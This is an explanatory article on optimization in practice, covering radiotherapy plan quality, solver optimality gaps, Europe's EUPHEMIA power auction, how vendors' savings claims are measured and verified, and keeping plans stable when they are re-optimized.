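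The team used a model that predicts the rectal dose a good planner could achieve, based on how far each part of the rectum is from the target. They first trained it on 20 good plans from the University of California San Diego and used it to identify the best tenth of the trial's plans. They then retrained the model on those 22 plans and applied it to all 219 patients. A second model converted the actual and achievable doses into risks of a rectal complication of grade 2 or higher, and the excess risk is the difference between the two.

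| Excess risk | Patients out of 219 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 percentage points | 94 | 42.9% |
| At least 10 percentage points | 20 | 9.1% |
| At least 15 percentage points | 2 | 0.9% |

The avoidable risk averaged 4.7 percentage points, or about 10 complications among the 219 patients. The risk model predicted about 40 complications in total, and 36 occurred.

To check that the better doses were achievable, the team made new plans for 30 patients. All but one matched the predicted rectal dose while giving the full prescribed dose to the same share of the target. On average the new plans did better than predicted, so the excess risk probably understates how far the original plans were from the best possible ones. The new plans made the dose within the target less even, though it stayed close to the trial's limits.

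The evidence from actual outcomes is weaker. Patients with difficult anatomy had a high risk even under a good plan, and their plans tended to have little excess risk, so Moore and colleagues compared two groups of 73 patients whose achievable risk was low. Six patients with good plans had complications, compared with 10 with weaker plans. This difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21), and they acknowledged that the sample was too small to show that weaker plans led to worse outcomes. Three of the researchers had research grants, consulting work and licensing agreements with Varian, which sells planning software.

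Many of the weak plans had met the trial's limits for the rectum. Those limits were the same for every patient, so a planner with an easy case could satisfy them and stop well short of what was possible.

### When one percent of dose matters

The risk model shows how much a small change in dose is worth. It first combines the doses in different parts of the rectum into a single effective dose,

D = (sum of v_i · D_i^(1/n))^n,

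where v_i is the share of the organ that receives dose D_i, and n is 0.09. Such a small n means that the hottest parts dominate. The risk is then

Φ((D − 76.9) / (0.13 · 76.9)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk is 50 percent at an effective dose of 76.9 Gy.

If a quarter of a patient's rectum receives 75 Gy and the rest no more than 40 Gy, the effective dose is 66.2 Gy and the risk is 14.2 percent. A better plan that shrinks the 75 Gy region to a fifth of the rectum lowers the effective dose to 64.9 Gy and the risk to 11.5 percent.

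Near this level, a 1 percent change in the effective dose changes the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. The average excess risk in the trial corresponds to a little over 2 Gy, or about 3.5 percent of the effective dose. A 3 percent allowance on the effective rectal dose would therefore add nearly as much risk as the average weak plan did. The slope of risk against dose is uncertain. When Moore and colleagues fitted the model to the complications in the trial, the best value for the factor taken here as 0.13 was 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.33.

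The dose a patient receives also differs from the calculated dose. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* plans for errors of up to 2 percent in the values A_ij. Movement can matter more, and *Automated Planning for Bias-Free Validation of Discrete Proton Arc Therapy* allows for the patient lying 3 mm out of place. In the Erasmus wish-list, the goal for the maximum dose falls from 43.7 Gy at 5 mm outside the target to 36.8 Gy at 15 mm, or about 0.7 Gy per millimeter. A 3 mm shift could therefore change the dose there by about 2 Gy, although shifts in different directions partly average out over many sessions.

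For a single patient, a 1 percent difference between two plans is smaller than these uncertainties. It can still matter across many patients, because an error in the dose calculation tends to affect both plans in the same direction, so the plan with the lower calculated dose is still better on average. If the effective dose to the rectum had been 1 percent higher in all 219 trial patients, the model would predict about three more complications.

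For other organs, a few percent makes little difference. The single-optimization method at Erasmus lowered the maximum doses to the spinal cord and brainstem, but van Haveren and colleagues thought this mattered little clinically, except for patients who may need radiation again.

### Automated planning in clinics

Planning by trial and error takes hours, and further rounds with the doctor can extend it to days, according to the review *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy*. The review also cites evidence that each day of delay raises the risk of death by 2 percent in high-grade gliomas, a group of aggressive brain tumors. For these patients, a plan ready a day sooner could be worth more than a slightly better one.

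ECHO, a system developed at Memorial Sloan Kettering, enforces the most important clinical limits as constraints, then optimizes target coverage and finally the dose to healthy organs. The full problems have hundreds of thousands of variables and are not convex. Convex approximations and other techniques cut the typical computing time to one or two hours, according to INFORMS's *Automated and Clinically Optimal Radiotherapy Cancer Treatment Planning*. With these approximations the plan is not guaranteed to be globally optimal, but the clinic can use it the same day.

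ECHO produced 640 plans for 523 patients from April 2017 to October 2018 (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2019, *Clinical Experience of Automated SBRT Paraspinal and Other Metastatic Tumor Planning*). The hospital later reported using it for over 6,000 patients.

Commercial software has adopted ranked goals too. *Evaluating CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Pancreatic Cancer Using Synthetic CBCT Data* explains that the Ethos system sorts goals into four levels of importance and addresses failures at the highest level first. Rennau and Hildebrandt's 2026 breast cancer study, *Objective-function-guided automated VMAT planning reduces OAR dose*, reports that automated planning lowered organ doses and reduced differences between planners without compromising the target.

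Manual planning is still common, the ECHO team writes in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the annual congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society. Systems that learn from past plans are hard to adapt when a clinic changes its protocols, and they perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, such as patients who have had radiation before.

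## Time limits, gap tolerances and heuristics in everyday use

Radiotherapy clinics accept approximate plans partly because patients can't wait for exact ones. Most users of optimization software also accept approximate solutions, often without noticing, because solvers such as Gurobi by default stop before the optimality gap reaches zero.

### What solvers call optimal

Gurobi's default relative tolerance of 0.01 percent allows a loss of up to $1,000 on a plan that costs $10 million. The solver also has an absolute tolerance, measured in the units of the objective, and it stops when the gap meets either one. The default absolute tolerance is one ten-billionth, according to Gurobi's *MIPGapAbs*, so in practice it has no effect. A company that wants to limit its loss to $500 per plan can set the absolute tolerance to 500 and the relative tolerance to nearly zero, so that the relative one doesn't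 stop the run first.

The solver labels a plan optimal whichever tolerance ends the run. Someone who sets a tolerance of 1 percent still sees the message "Optimal solution found", with the tolerance in brackets. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (Kempke, Kunt and colleagues, 2025) explains that to "solve" a MIP usually means to find a plan within the target gap, and that researchers call any such plan optimal.

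The final gap can be much smaller than the tolerance because it falls in jumps. Gurobi's *About the MIPgap* discusses a run with a 1 percent tolerance that ended within 0.01 percent because a heuristic had found a very good plan.

Gurobi advises users always to set a positive gap tolerance, partly for numerical reasons. Computers calculate with a limited number of digits, so Gurobi treats a variable as a whole number if its value is within 0.00001 of a whole number. Suppose a model lets a warehouse ship up to 1 million parcels if its yes-or-no variable is 1, and none if it is 0. A value of 0.00001 counts as closed but still lets 10 parcels leave, at almost no rent. Because the solver satisfies the rules only approximately, proving a gap of exactly zero makes little sense.

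### Why the bound rises slowly

Long runs often spend most of their computing time raising the bound. This can take an extremely long time even for a small problem whose best plan is obvious.

A ship must carry exactly 21 tons of ballast. The crew has 21 identical free 2-ton crates and one 1-ton bag that costs $100. The crates always total an even number of tons, so the crew needs the bag. A solver can find the best plan, 10 crates and the bag, almost immediately.

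The LP relaxation allows half a crate, so it loads 10.5 crates at no cost, which gives a bound of $0 and a gap of 100 percent. The solver then branches on one crate after another. As long as a branch has loaded at most 10 crates and excluded at most 10, the relaxation can still complete the load at no cost by using half a crate. After ten rounds of branching, all 1,024 branches have a bound of $0. With 101 crates and a load of 101 tons, the bound would still be $0 after 50 rounds, when there would be more than 10^15 branches.

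A cutting plane solves this example immediately. At most 10 whole crates fit into 21 tons, and once that rule is added, the relaxed solution must include the bag. Real schedules contain similar patterns, such as identical power plants that could swap places, and the solver may not find a cut that removes them all. Gurobi warns that smaller gaps take exponentially more effort and improve the plan only marginally. For example, the last part of PJM's seven-day run raised the bound without improving the plan.

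For some problems, finding a workable plan is harder than finding a good bound. Kempke and colleagues modeled the German power system in 2030, hour by hour for a whole year, including decisions on which gas plants and power lines to build. The relaxed plan cost almost as much as the best workable one, so the bound was good from the start, but turning the relaxed plan into one that could be carried out was difficult.

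Across 1,000 smaller versions of the model, an average of 82 percent of the whole-number variables already had their values in the optimal plan, and rounding to the nearest whole number raised the share to 94 percent. Each of these models has about 35,000 such variables, so about 2,000 would still be wrong, and the rounded plan might break a rule, such as a plant's minimum running time. The largest models have 24 million variables, and a commercial solver may need several days to find any feasible plan for them.

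Kempke and colleagues therefore wrote heuristics for these models. One of them, fix-and-propagate, sets decisions one at a time and works out what each one forces, without solving the relaxation. Their approach found feasible plans 20 to 100 times faster than Gurobi, with gaps between 1 and 35 percent. For some models that Gurobi could not solve in two days, fix-and-propagate found a plan in under an hour.

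### Data error larger than the gap

Kempke and colleagues argue that practitioners usually prefer a good plan in an acceptable time, and that an exact optimum is of questionable value when the data are uncertain. Their inputs include weather and future costs, so they solve the model for many possible versions of the data. A method that is 20 times faster can cover 20 weather years in the time an exact solver needs for one.

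Data error is a good reason to stop the solver early only if it affects the competing plans differently. Suppose one schedule spends $30 million on gas, another spends $20 million, and the gas price turns out 10 percent higher than forecast. The first schedule's cost rises by $3 million and the second's by $2 million, which changes the difference between them by $1 million. Spending hours to find a schedule that is $50,000 cheaper on paper is then hardly worthwhile. But if both schedules use the same amount of gas, the error cancels out and the $50,000 saving remains.

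A loose tolerance causes trouble when planners compare two runs of the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the German system would cost €50 billion without a new power line and €49.8 billion with it. With a 1 percent tolerance, each run can stop up to about €500 million above its optimum. The solver might return €50.02 billion without the line and €50.1 billion with it, so the line would appear to raise costs.

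Planners can avoid this mistake by comparing a plan with a bound. If the best plan found that includes the line costs €49.9 billion, and the solver has proved that every plan without it costs at least €49.95 billion, the line saves at least €50 million. This works only with small gaps, so planners can't tell from plans with gaps of 35 percent whether the line is worth building.

A tolerance can also be small for a whole system and large for one participant, as MISO and ERCOT found.

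### Why routing software reports no bound

Delivery companies rarely see an optimality gap, because their heuristics find good routes by comparing routes with one another. Measuring the gap also requires a bound that holds for every possible route, which takes a separate calculation.

Suppose six customers live in two villages, three in each. Any two customers in the same village are 1 km apart, and any two in different villages are 10 km apart. The shortest round trip that visits all six is 24 km, with two 1 km legs in each village and two 10 km legs between the villages.

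A van needs one road into each customer and one road out, which gives a simple lower bound on the route's length. The two shortest roads at each customer add up to 2 km, or 12 km for all six. This total counts every road twice, once at each end, so no route can be shorter than 6 km. A company that used this bound would see a gap of 75 percent even on the shortest route.

The bound is weak because the relaxed plan can consist of two separate loops, one in each village. Adding a rule that the van must travel between the villages at least twice raises the bound to 24 km. But 150 stops can be divided into two groups in more than 10^44 ways, and each division has its own rule. Exact methods add only the rules that the current relaxed plan breaks, and may still have to branch.

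On Amazon's routes, the exact method of Cook, Held and Helsgaun took over a hundred times as long as a heuristic that was almost as good. UPS's ORION has only seconds to plan each route. Its penalties for unfamiliar positions would make a tight bound on the optimum harder to calculate, and a driver who is about to leave doesn't need one.

### Europe's daily power auction

The time limit is the main stopping rule in one of the largest optimization problems solved every day. Power exchanges in 27 European countries run a joint auction, Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), for electricity to be delivered the next day. An algorithm called EUPHEMIA decides which orders to accept and sets the prices. N-SIDE, the company that develops it, reports a traded volume of 1,840 terawatt-hours in 2024. N-SIDE's *How do modern power market auction work* gives an average of about 250,000 orders, after combining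 those with the same place, time and price.

EUPHEMIA maximizes economic surplus, the gain to buyers and sellers plus the revenue from moving power between zones with different prices. If all orders were simple hourly ones, a standard solver could treat this as a continuous problem. But many sellers use block orders, which offer a fixed amount over several hours at one average price, because a plant with high start-up costs can't profitably run for a single hour. EUPHEMIA must usually accept the whole block or none of it, so each block needs a yes-or-no variable. The *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (PCR PXs, 2024), by the exchanges that developed the algorithm, describes the problem as a mixed-integer quadratic program.

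Prices make the problem harder. In a made-up example, buyers need 100 MW for one hour. Plant A offers up to 70 MW at €30 per megawatt-hour, and plant C up to 100 MW at €50. Plant B offers a block of exactly 50 MW at €40.

| | Block accepted | Block rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A, B and C | 50, 50 and 0 MW | 70, 0 and 30 MW |
| Total cost at offered prices | €3,500 | €3,600 |
| Price per megawatt-hour | €30 | €50 |
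| Buyers pay | €3,000 | €5,000 |
| Profit of plant B | −€500 | €0 |

Accepting plant B's block is €100 cheaper, but plant A has spare capacity, so the price is €30 and plant B loses money. A U.S. system operator would accept the block and give plant B a make-whole payment of €500. The European rules forbid accepting the block in this case, but they allow EUPHEMIA to reject a block that would have been profitable at the published price. EUPHEMIA therefore rejects plant B's block, even though the owner asked for €40 and the price without the block is €50. Traders call this a paradoxically rejected block.

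EUPHEMIA handles the price rule inside the branch-and-bound search. In the example, its relaxation would accept 60 percent of the block at a total cost of €3,300, so the algorithm branches on the block. With the block accepted, it finds the plan for €3,500 but no prices that satisfy the rules, so it adds a cut that excludes this selection. With the block rejected, it finds the plan for €3,600 and a valid price of €50. No branches remain, so €3,600 is the best result the rules permit, although its gap to the first bound is 8 percent.

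### When the auction must stop

EUPHEMIA is tuned to find a valid result as early as possible and then improve it. One part of the program searches for selections of orders, while others test whether valid prices exist and try to put rejected blocks back in. The search ends when it has covered every branch or reached the time limit.

If EUPHEMIA has no valid result at the time limit, it continues until it finds one or reaches a further limit. If it reaches the further limit without a valid result, the session fails. Markets may then have to run separately, which traders call decoupling, with back-up auctions for the right to send power across borders. A late result therefore does much more harm than a slightly worse one. PCR PXs acknowledge that on difficult days users can't expect EUPHEMIA to find the optimum.

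A time limit also makes the result depend on the computer. A faster machine examines more selections in the same time, and parallel parts of the program may finish in a different order between runs. The exchanges need to be able to reproduce a result because near-equal results lead to different payments for participants. EUPHEMIA therefore measures time in units of completed computation, which stay the same between runs on the same machine, though a few steps still depend on the ordinary clock.

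Even a tiny gap looks expensive in an auction this large. N-SIDE puts the average surplus in 2024 at €11.8 billion a day, so a gap of 0.01 percent is €1.2 million a day, or about €430 million a year. But that surplus is roughly €2,300 for each megawatt-hour traded, far more than power normally costs, because many buyers bid at or near the price cap to be sure of getting power.

If the average price were €80, the traded power would be worth about €400 million a day. Limiting the loss to 0.1 percent of that value would require a gap of about 0.003 percent of the surplus. A tolerance that looks very strict by U.S. system operators' standards would therefore be ordinary here.

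### Fifteen-minute prices

Wind and solar output can change a lot within an hour, and hourly prices don't reflect those changes. *Common set of requirements for the price coupling algorithm* (2024), from the EU energy regulator ACER, requires EUPHEMIA to handle 15-minute, 30-minute and hourly orders together. According to N-SIDE, the exchanges and grid operators concluded in 2021 that EUPHEMIA could not manage 15-minute periods without major upgrades and more computing time.

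The change increased the number of periods in the problem from 24 to 168, counting periods of all three lengths. The exchanges had already raised the time limit from 12 to 17 minutes, which EXAA, an Austrian power exchange, said would help avoid decoupling. This time they raised it to 30 minutes. The table shows the timetable planned in the Market Coupling Steering Committee's *Update on SDAC SIDC* (2024).

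| Step | 17-minute limit | 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges stop taking orders | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Calculation starts | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| Calculation ends | 12:27 | 12:40 |
| Exchanges publish preliminary results | 12:45 | 12:51 |

The calculation got 13 more minutes, but traders wait only 6 minutes longer because the time between the end of the calculation and publication is 7 minutes shorter.

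The price of power for an hour must also equal the average of the prices for the shorter periods within it, or traders could profit by buying the hour and selling it back in pieces. N-SIDE's *SDAC's move to 15-minute market time units* (2025) gives an example with half-hours. Sellers offer 200 MW at €120 in the first half-hour and 400 MW at €50 in the second, and a buyer wants 300 MW for the whole hour at up to €100. EUPHEMIA can match only the 200 MW available in the first half-hour. The buyer's order is partly filled, so it sets the hourly price at €100, and the second seller's order sets the price of the second half-hour at €50. The price of the first half-hour must then be €150 to bring the average to €100.

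This can conflict with the price cap of €4,000. If the buyer had offered €3,500, the first half-hour would have to cost €6,950. EUPHEMIA would cap it at €4,000, which would lower the hourly price to €2,025. The buyer would still get only 200 MW, despite offering far more than that price. N-SIDE explains that no algorithm can avoid such cases while keeping price caps and making the payments balance, so a longer run would not help this buyer.

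SDAC (2025) had scheduled the change for June 2025, but it took effect on 30 September, for delivery the next day. In October, market participants asked why some results had arrived late and how often EUPHEMIA had rejected 30-minute and hourly orders in this way. Both requests were closed by March 2026, according to the NEMO Committee's *MCCG March 2026 Q+A* (2026).

Some delays come from input data rather than the solver. The Market Coupling Steering Committee's *MCCG Session File* (2025) describes a day, before the change, when a regional system supplied inconsistent grid data. At 13:50 the organizers sent the standard warning of a possible full decoupling, and they published the results at 14:08.

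### What faster solvers have changed

An operator can use faster methods to reach a smaller gap or solve a larger problem in the same time. Europe's auction used them to solve a larger problem. N-SIDE's *Single Day-Ahead Coupling* reports that a simpler order type for sellers who require a minimum income cut the time to find a solution by 34 percent. A new way of representing long-term transmission rights cut it by 56 percent. Even with such improvements, the exchanges needed a longer time limit for the 15-minute market.

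Graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once, have recently become useful for MIPs as well. *Expanding the Focus* (2026), from the optimization software vendor GAMS, introduces MIPfeas, a benchmark of how well solvers find good solutions rather than how fast they prove optimality. Lower scores are better. On one NVIDIA machine, a new version of NVIDIA's GPU solver, cuOpt, cut the average score by about half, from 0.0887 to 0.0426, with no change in hardware. Moving from an H100 processor to the newer B200, with newer software as well, lowered the score from 0.0651 to 0.0383.

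These gains improve the incumbent, not the bound. They should help most with models like those of Kempke and colleagues, where the bound is good from the start but any usable plan is hard to find. If a run finds the best schedule early, a faster search for schedules would save little time, because the solver still has to raise the bound.

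## What savings claims are measured against

The same new plan can save one company 9 percent and another 0.9 percent, depending on how each company planned before. Most published savings figures compare a new method with an old one, so a reader who doesn't know the old method can't tell how much of the saving came from the last few percent of optimality.

### From a manual plan to the optimum

A day's deliveries might cost 110 when a dispatcher plans them by hand and 103 with a simple heuristic, such as always driving to the nearest remaining customer. A strong heuristic, which repeatedly improves parts of a complete plan as American's TRIP and UPS's ORION do, would reach 101. A MIP solver that stops at a small proven gap would reach 100.1, and the optimum would be 100.

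| Method | Cost | Saved by this step | Share of the total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual plan | 110 | | |
| Simple heuristic | 103 | 7 | 70% |
| Strong heuristic | 101 | 2 | 20% |
| Solver with a small proven gap | 100.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Optimum | 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The solver's vendor could truthfully advertise a saving of 9 percent over manual planning, 2.8 percent over the simple heuristic or 0.9 percent over the strong one. A customer that already uses a strong heuristic should expect to save about 0.9 percent.

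UPS measures ORION's savings against the routes its drivers chose, so they are savings over human plans. American's crew savings, CAISO's $27 million from adopting MIP and the 0.7 percent of computing capacity that Google recovered are all savings over older software. CAISO's other figure, $25 million a year, compares a solver with itself at a looser tolerance, so it is the only one of the five that measures what the last steps in the table are worth.

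### Filling trailers at a parcel company

Few studies report several of these steps for the same real problem. *Optimization-based Learning for Dynamic Load Planning in Trucking Service Networks* (2023) does so for a small, a medium and a large terminal of a parcel company. Planners there decide how many trailers to send to each of the next terminals and which parcels go where, aiming to use as little trailer capacity as possible. Many parcels can travel through an alternate terminal, so a planner can sometimes fill a half-empty trailer instead of sending another one.

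The baseline is a greedy heuristic that builds a plan by solving a long series of linear programs. One alternative is a machine learning model trained on solved cases to predict the number of trailers, with a small MIP to repair any prediction that didn't work. The other is Gurobi, run on the full problem with various time limits. The table shows how much of the greedy heuristic's optimality gap each better method closed.

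| | Small terminal | Medium terminal | Large terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of the greedy heuristic | 3.84% | 12.85% | 17.01% |
| Share closed by the learned method | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Further share closed by Gurobi in 1 minute | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| Further share closed by Gurobi in 30 minutes | 0% | 0.2% | 7% |
| Share still open | 13% | 11% | 5% |

The learned method took at most 2.5 seconds and closed about 70 percent of the gap at all three terminals. The other 29 minutes of Gurobi's run achieved almost nothing except at the large terminal. The last row is only an upper limit on what a perfect plan could add, and the solver's bound is weak on this problem.

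The researchers also built plans with the rule that human planners follow, which fills the preferred terminal first and then the alternates one by one. The optimized plans needed 12 to 15 percent less trailer capacity, which means the planners' rule used 14 to 18 percent more than the optimized plans. The greedy heuristic was about as far from the optimum at the medium and large terminals, so a heuristic isn't always better than manual planning. Most of the improvement came from optimizing with just one alternate terminal for each group of parcels, and allowing all the alternates added little.

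These percentages measure trailer capacity, not money. A company that rents extra trailers on busy days would save the rental cost, but one with idle trailers in its yard might save only some of the driving.

### Why claims come out too high

A weak baseline makes any method look good. Jeppesen, which sells crew-planning software, advertises that airlines typically achieve "cost savings or operational efficiency gains" of 3 to 15 percent, without naming a baseline. At large U.S. fleets, planned excess pay is below 1 percent of flying pay, so better pairings alone could not cut pay by 3 percent. The range may be realistic for a small airline that plans by hand, or may refer to something other than money.

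Routific, which sells route optimization software, says in its guide *How To Improve Delivery Efficiency* that such software can reduce mileage by 20 to 30 percent. In the 2018 Amazon data, replacing the drivers' routes with the shortest possible ones would have cut driving time by about 11 percent. A company that saves 20 to 30 percent must have started with much worse routes than those drivers did, or with a poor division of customers among its vans.

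An outdated baseline has a similar effect. If every product on the market now reaches a cost of 101, a company that still compares its results with the manual plan's cost of 110 credits its software with savings that any competing product would also deliver.

Forecast savings may also fail to appear. The U.S. Postal Service expected its Regional Transportation Optimization plan to save money, but its inspector general found that a pilot had raised costs and worsened service, according to Government Executive's *IG, regulator bash USPS plans to slow some mail delivery* (2025). The inspector general's office also audited 15 regions that had adopted Local Transportation Optimization. Their transportation spending was $7.13 million higher than in the same period a year earlier, according to a summary of USPS OIG's *Network Changes*. Higher prices may explain part of the increase. Managers had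 trouble calculating the actual savings because they had not kept an accurate list of the offices they had changed.

Forecasts of routing savings usually assume that drivers will follow the computed route. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, examined 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers often went to a nearby stop instead of the one the software recommended, particularly on complex routes and in heavy traffic. Their routes and travel times were longer than the predicted optimum, especially for inexperienced drivers. At Amazon, some of the extra driving probably saved time at the stops, but Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that the deviations in Shanghai were inefficient. In either case, a company that budgets for the full computed saving will fall short of it.

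Companies often improve their data and working methods when they install a solver, and the solver may get credit for all the savings. UPS avoided some of this confusion by counting ORION's savings separately from those of its earlier planning system. The earlier system, which did not use an algorithm to order stops, saved 85 million miles a year, and ORION saved another 100 million.

Even ORION's savings figure may include some driving saved by UPS's earlier data corrections rather than by the optimization. INFORMS's *‘ORION’ delivers success for UPS* (2016) quotes Mike Trick, who chaired the committee that gave ORION a prize that year, praising the team for recognizing that "this isn't just about optimization". He thought the project would have failed without correct data and rules.

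The Postal Service's Dynamic Route Optimization program made two changes together, according to USPS OIG's *Postal Service Dynamic Route Optimization and Cost Savings Initiative*. It replaced fixed-price trucking contracts with payment per mile, and it introduced software that planned trips each week based on mail volume. A lower trucking bill could come from the contracts, the software or both. The Postal Service spent about $6.59 million on piloting the program.

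### How the Edelman Award checks benefits

ORION won the Franz Edelman Award, the main prize for applied operations research. The award dates from 1972, and INFORMS, the field's professional society, now runs it. INFORMS's *Edelman Award* puts the total impact of the finalists' projects at over $419 billion. Only projects already in use can win, and the judges traditionally give the most weight to the size of the benefit.

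Robert Fildes and John Ranyard, two researchers who checked entries, describe the process in INFORMS's *Inside the Edelman Competition* (2005). A committee selects about 15 semifinalists, setting aside what it calls "green apples", entries whose savings nobody can fully validate yet. A verifier then interviews each semifinalist's project team, as well as senior executives at the client who were not directly involved in the work. In 2004, executives at the electronics company Philips confirmed savings of more than €50 million to Fildes and Ranyard. The year before, the pair had doubted that another successful project met the standard of previous finalists, and it did not reach the final.

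These interviews can expose a system that nobody uses or a figure that the client's executives don't recognize. They are much less likely to expose a weak baseline, because the verifier doesn't rerun the old method on the same days. Semifinalists now have to discuss how they estimated their benefits, so verifiers can ask about the baseline. But the executives who vouch for a figure may want their company to win.

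When a project reaches the final, its verifier normally becomes the team's coach and helps it present its savings as effectively as possible. The competition keeps coaches at some distance from the judges, and a coach of the 2019 winner recalled in INFORMS (2019) that messages to the judges had to go through the committee's chair.

In *Anatomy of the Edelman*, Gorman, Nittala and Alden (2020) analyzed 296 Edelman Award finalists from 1972 to 2019. To compare projects, they added each one's realized savings to at most two years of anticipated savings, so the total, which had reached $292 billion by 2018, is partly a forecast. Many finalists also relied on methods other than optimization, such as forecasting or simulation, so the total doesn't measure what solvers save. Optimization techniques made up 28 percent of the methods that finalists listed as keywords.

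A few very large projects dominate the total, so the average saving was $1.1 billion while the median was $200 million. The median better represents a typical finalist, but finalists were themselves selected for success. The 2019 competition had 26 applications and six finalists, and Gorman and colleagues had no data on the entries that did not become finalists. Companies whose projects failed had little reason to apply. UPS published the failure of its first routing software, but only as part of its account of the version that won.

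Gorman and colleagues cite an earlier study of 42 private-sector finalists from 1989 to 1998, which found that about 60 percent continued to provide value. In their own study, they recorded the benefits claimed at the time of the award and did not check what happened later.

Projects that claimed over $1 billion won the prize 24 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for those below $100 million, but the project with the largest claim won in only 11 of 46 years. A team could improve its chances by exaggerating, but it would have to defend its claim in the interviews and still might not win.

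### Company accountants and vendor case studies

Holland and colleagues explain that UPS's Business Information Analysis group had already estimated and verified ORION's savings. The group reports to the chief financial officer and had no stake in ORION. UPS also documented the savings in its reports to financial agencies. A finance department has reason to be careful with such figures, because managers may cut a depot's budget by the amount it is said to have saved, and an exaggerated figure would then leave the depot short of money.

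The project team tracked each depot before, during and after the switch to ORION, and moved on only once the depot had shown a set level of improvement for at least two weeks. This catches depots where ORION isn't working, but two weeks is short, and drivers may work differently while a deployment team is watching. Because the rollout took years, UPS could also have compared depots using ORION with similar ones still waiting for it, but Holland and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

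Vendor case studies usually provide much less evidence of savings than UPS, where the finance chief's staff calculated them. Gurobi's *NordStar* describes a Russian airline with 10 aircraft that replaced manual crew planning with software built on Gurobi's solver. The airline's chief financial officer praises "significant improvements" in costs, punctuality and employee satisfaction, but the case study gives no figures for any of them.

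NordStar's software went live in early 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted air travel, so comparing crew costs before and after would have shown very little about the software's effect.

### Comparisons with a control group

A control group goes through the same disruptions without the new method, which helps separate the method's effect from theirs. Salhieh, Shehadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating vehicle tracking and routing systems in retail distribution management*, compared the performance of 16 delivery vehicles before and after tracking and routing systems were introduced. If customers had ordered more after the change, each vehicle would have delivered more per trip even without the new systems. Comparing the change with that of similar vehicles still using the old system would remove this effect.

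Online companies can run such comparisons easily because they can assign customers to groups at random. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) describes an online marketplace experiment comparing two versions of a linear programming method with the scoring rule it was meant to replace. Each shopper stayed in one group, and all three groups shopped over the same period, so a busy week would affect them equally.

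A randomized experiment can still have a baseline far from the optimum. According to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), Feldman and colleagues tested a new method for choosing which products to display on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. The method used a model of how customers choose among the products on offer to find the best set to show. It produced 28 percent more revenue than Alibaba's existing machine learning method. Because it changed the model as well as the optimization, the 28 percent does not measure the value of solving the old problem more precisely.

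*A Causal Approach for Business Optimization* (2022) reports an experiment at Worthy, an online marketplace where sales staff contact people who have registered an item to sell. The staff received an algorithm's recommendations for 1,722 items and handled another 1,781 without recommendations. Owners delivered 10.52 percent of the items in the first group and 8.61 percent in the second, a relative increase of 22 percent.

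Staff followed the recommendations for only 54 percent of the items, and the control group acted in line with them anyway for 29 percent, so the recommendations changed what staff did for about 25 percent of the items. If they made a difference only in those cases, they raised the delivery rate for those items by about 7.6 percentage points. But staff who received recommendations also contacted 51 percent of owners, compared with 36 percent in the control group, so some of the gain may have come from making more calls.

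The increase was large, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.026 in a one-sided test). The number of items needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1 percent increase as clearly would take nearly 500 times as many items, or about 1.7 million. Few companies could test the last step from 100.1 to 100 this way. They can measure it more easily by solving the same past days at two tolerances, as Sioshansi and Tignor did for New England, but this measures only the planned saving.

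## Keeping the plan stable when it is re-optimized

Re-solving past days at two tolerances shows what the last fraction of a percent is worth on paper, but it leaves out the disruption of switching plans. Companies re-solve most planning problems as forecasts change and vehicles break down, when people are already following the previous plan. Drivers have learned their routes, and customers know when to expect a delivery. Plan stability, which some researchers call persistence, is how little a new plan differs from the one in use.

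*Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) describes a U.S. Coast Guard district that re-optimized its schedule without trying to keep it stable. The district used a MIP to assign 16 cutters (patrol vessels) to patrols, maintenance and training for each week of a quarter, while minimizing transit time. In summer 1994, after the district had approved its schedule, a three-week period in which the cutter *Sanibel* was unavailable moved back by three weeks. The new optimal schedule added or removed 52 patrol weeks, affecting 11 of the 16 cutters and 12 of the 13 weeks. Brown and colleagues judged it impractical for managers.

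Brown and colleagues then changed the model to keep as much of the old schedule as possible. The new schedule had 11 such changes, five of them for the *Sanibel* itself, and took no more than the 570 transit hours of the original. They do not say how many hours the version with 52 changes took, so it is unknown how many transit hours, if any, the extra stability added.

### Why a small change can move the optimum

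Re-optimizing can change a plan substantially because very different plans often cost nearly the same. Suppose a delivery company has four drivers and four routes. The table gives invented daily costs, in dollars, for each driver on each route.

| Driver | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 248 | 270 | 270 |
| B | 260 | 250 | 246 | 270 |
| C | 261 | 270 | 250 | 246 |
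| D | 260 | 270 | 270 | 250 |

Until yesterday, driver A drove route 1, B route 2, C route 3 and D route 4. This plan cost $995 a day, the least of the 24 possible assignments. Then a road closure near A's home raised the cost of sending A to route 1 from $245 to $280, so the plan now costs $1,030. The cheapest plan now costs $1,000, but it gives all four drivers a new route although the closure affects only A. Before the closure, it cost only $5 more than the old plan.

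### Penalties and cost caps

The company can limit the changes in two standard ways. One is to add a penalty to the objective:

minimize c·x + p · (number of changes),

where p is the penalty for each change. If x̄ is the current plan and all decisions are yes or no, the number of changes is the sum of x_j over the decisions that were 0 in x̄, plus the sum of 1 − x_j over those that were 1. This count, the Hamming distance, is linear, so the problem remains a MIP. In the example, giving a driver a new route changes two variables, so it is simpler to count drivers.

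The other way is to cap the cost. The company first solves the ordinary model to find the lowest cost z*, then solves a second one:

minimize the number of changes, subject to c·x ≤ (1 + δ) · z* and all the original constraints.

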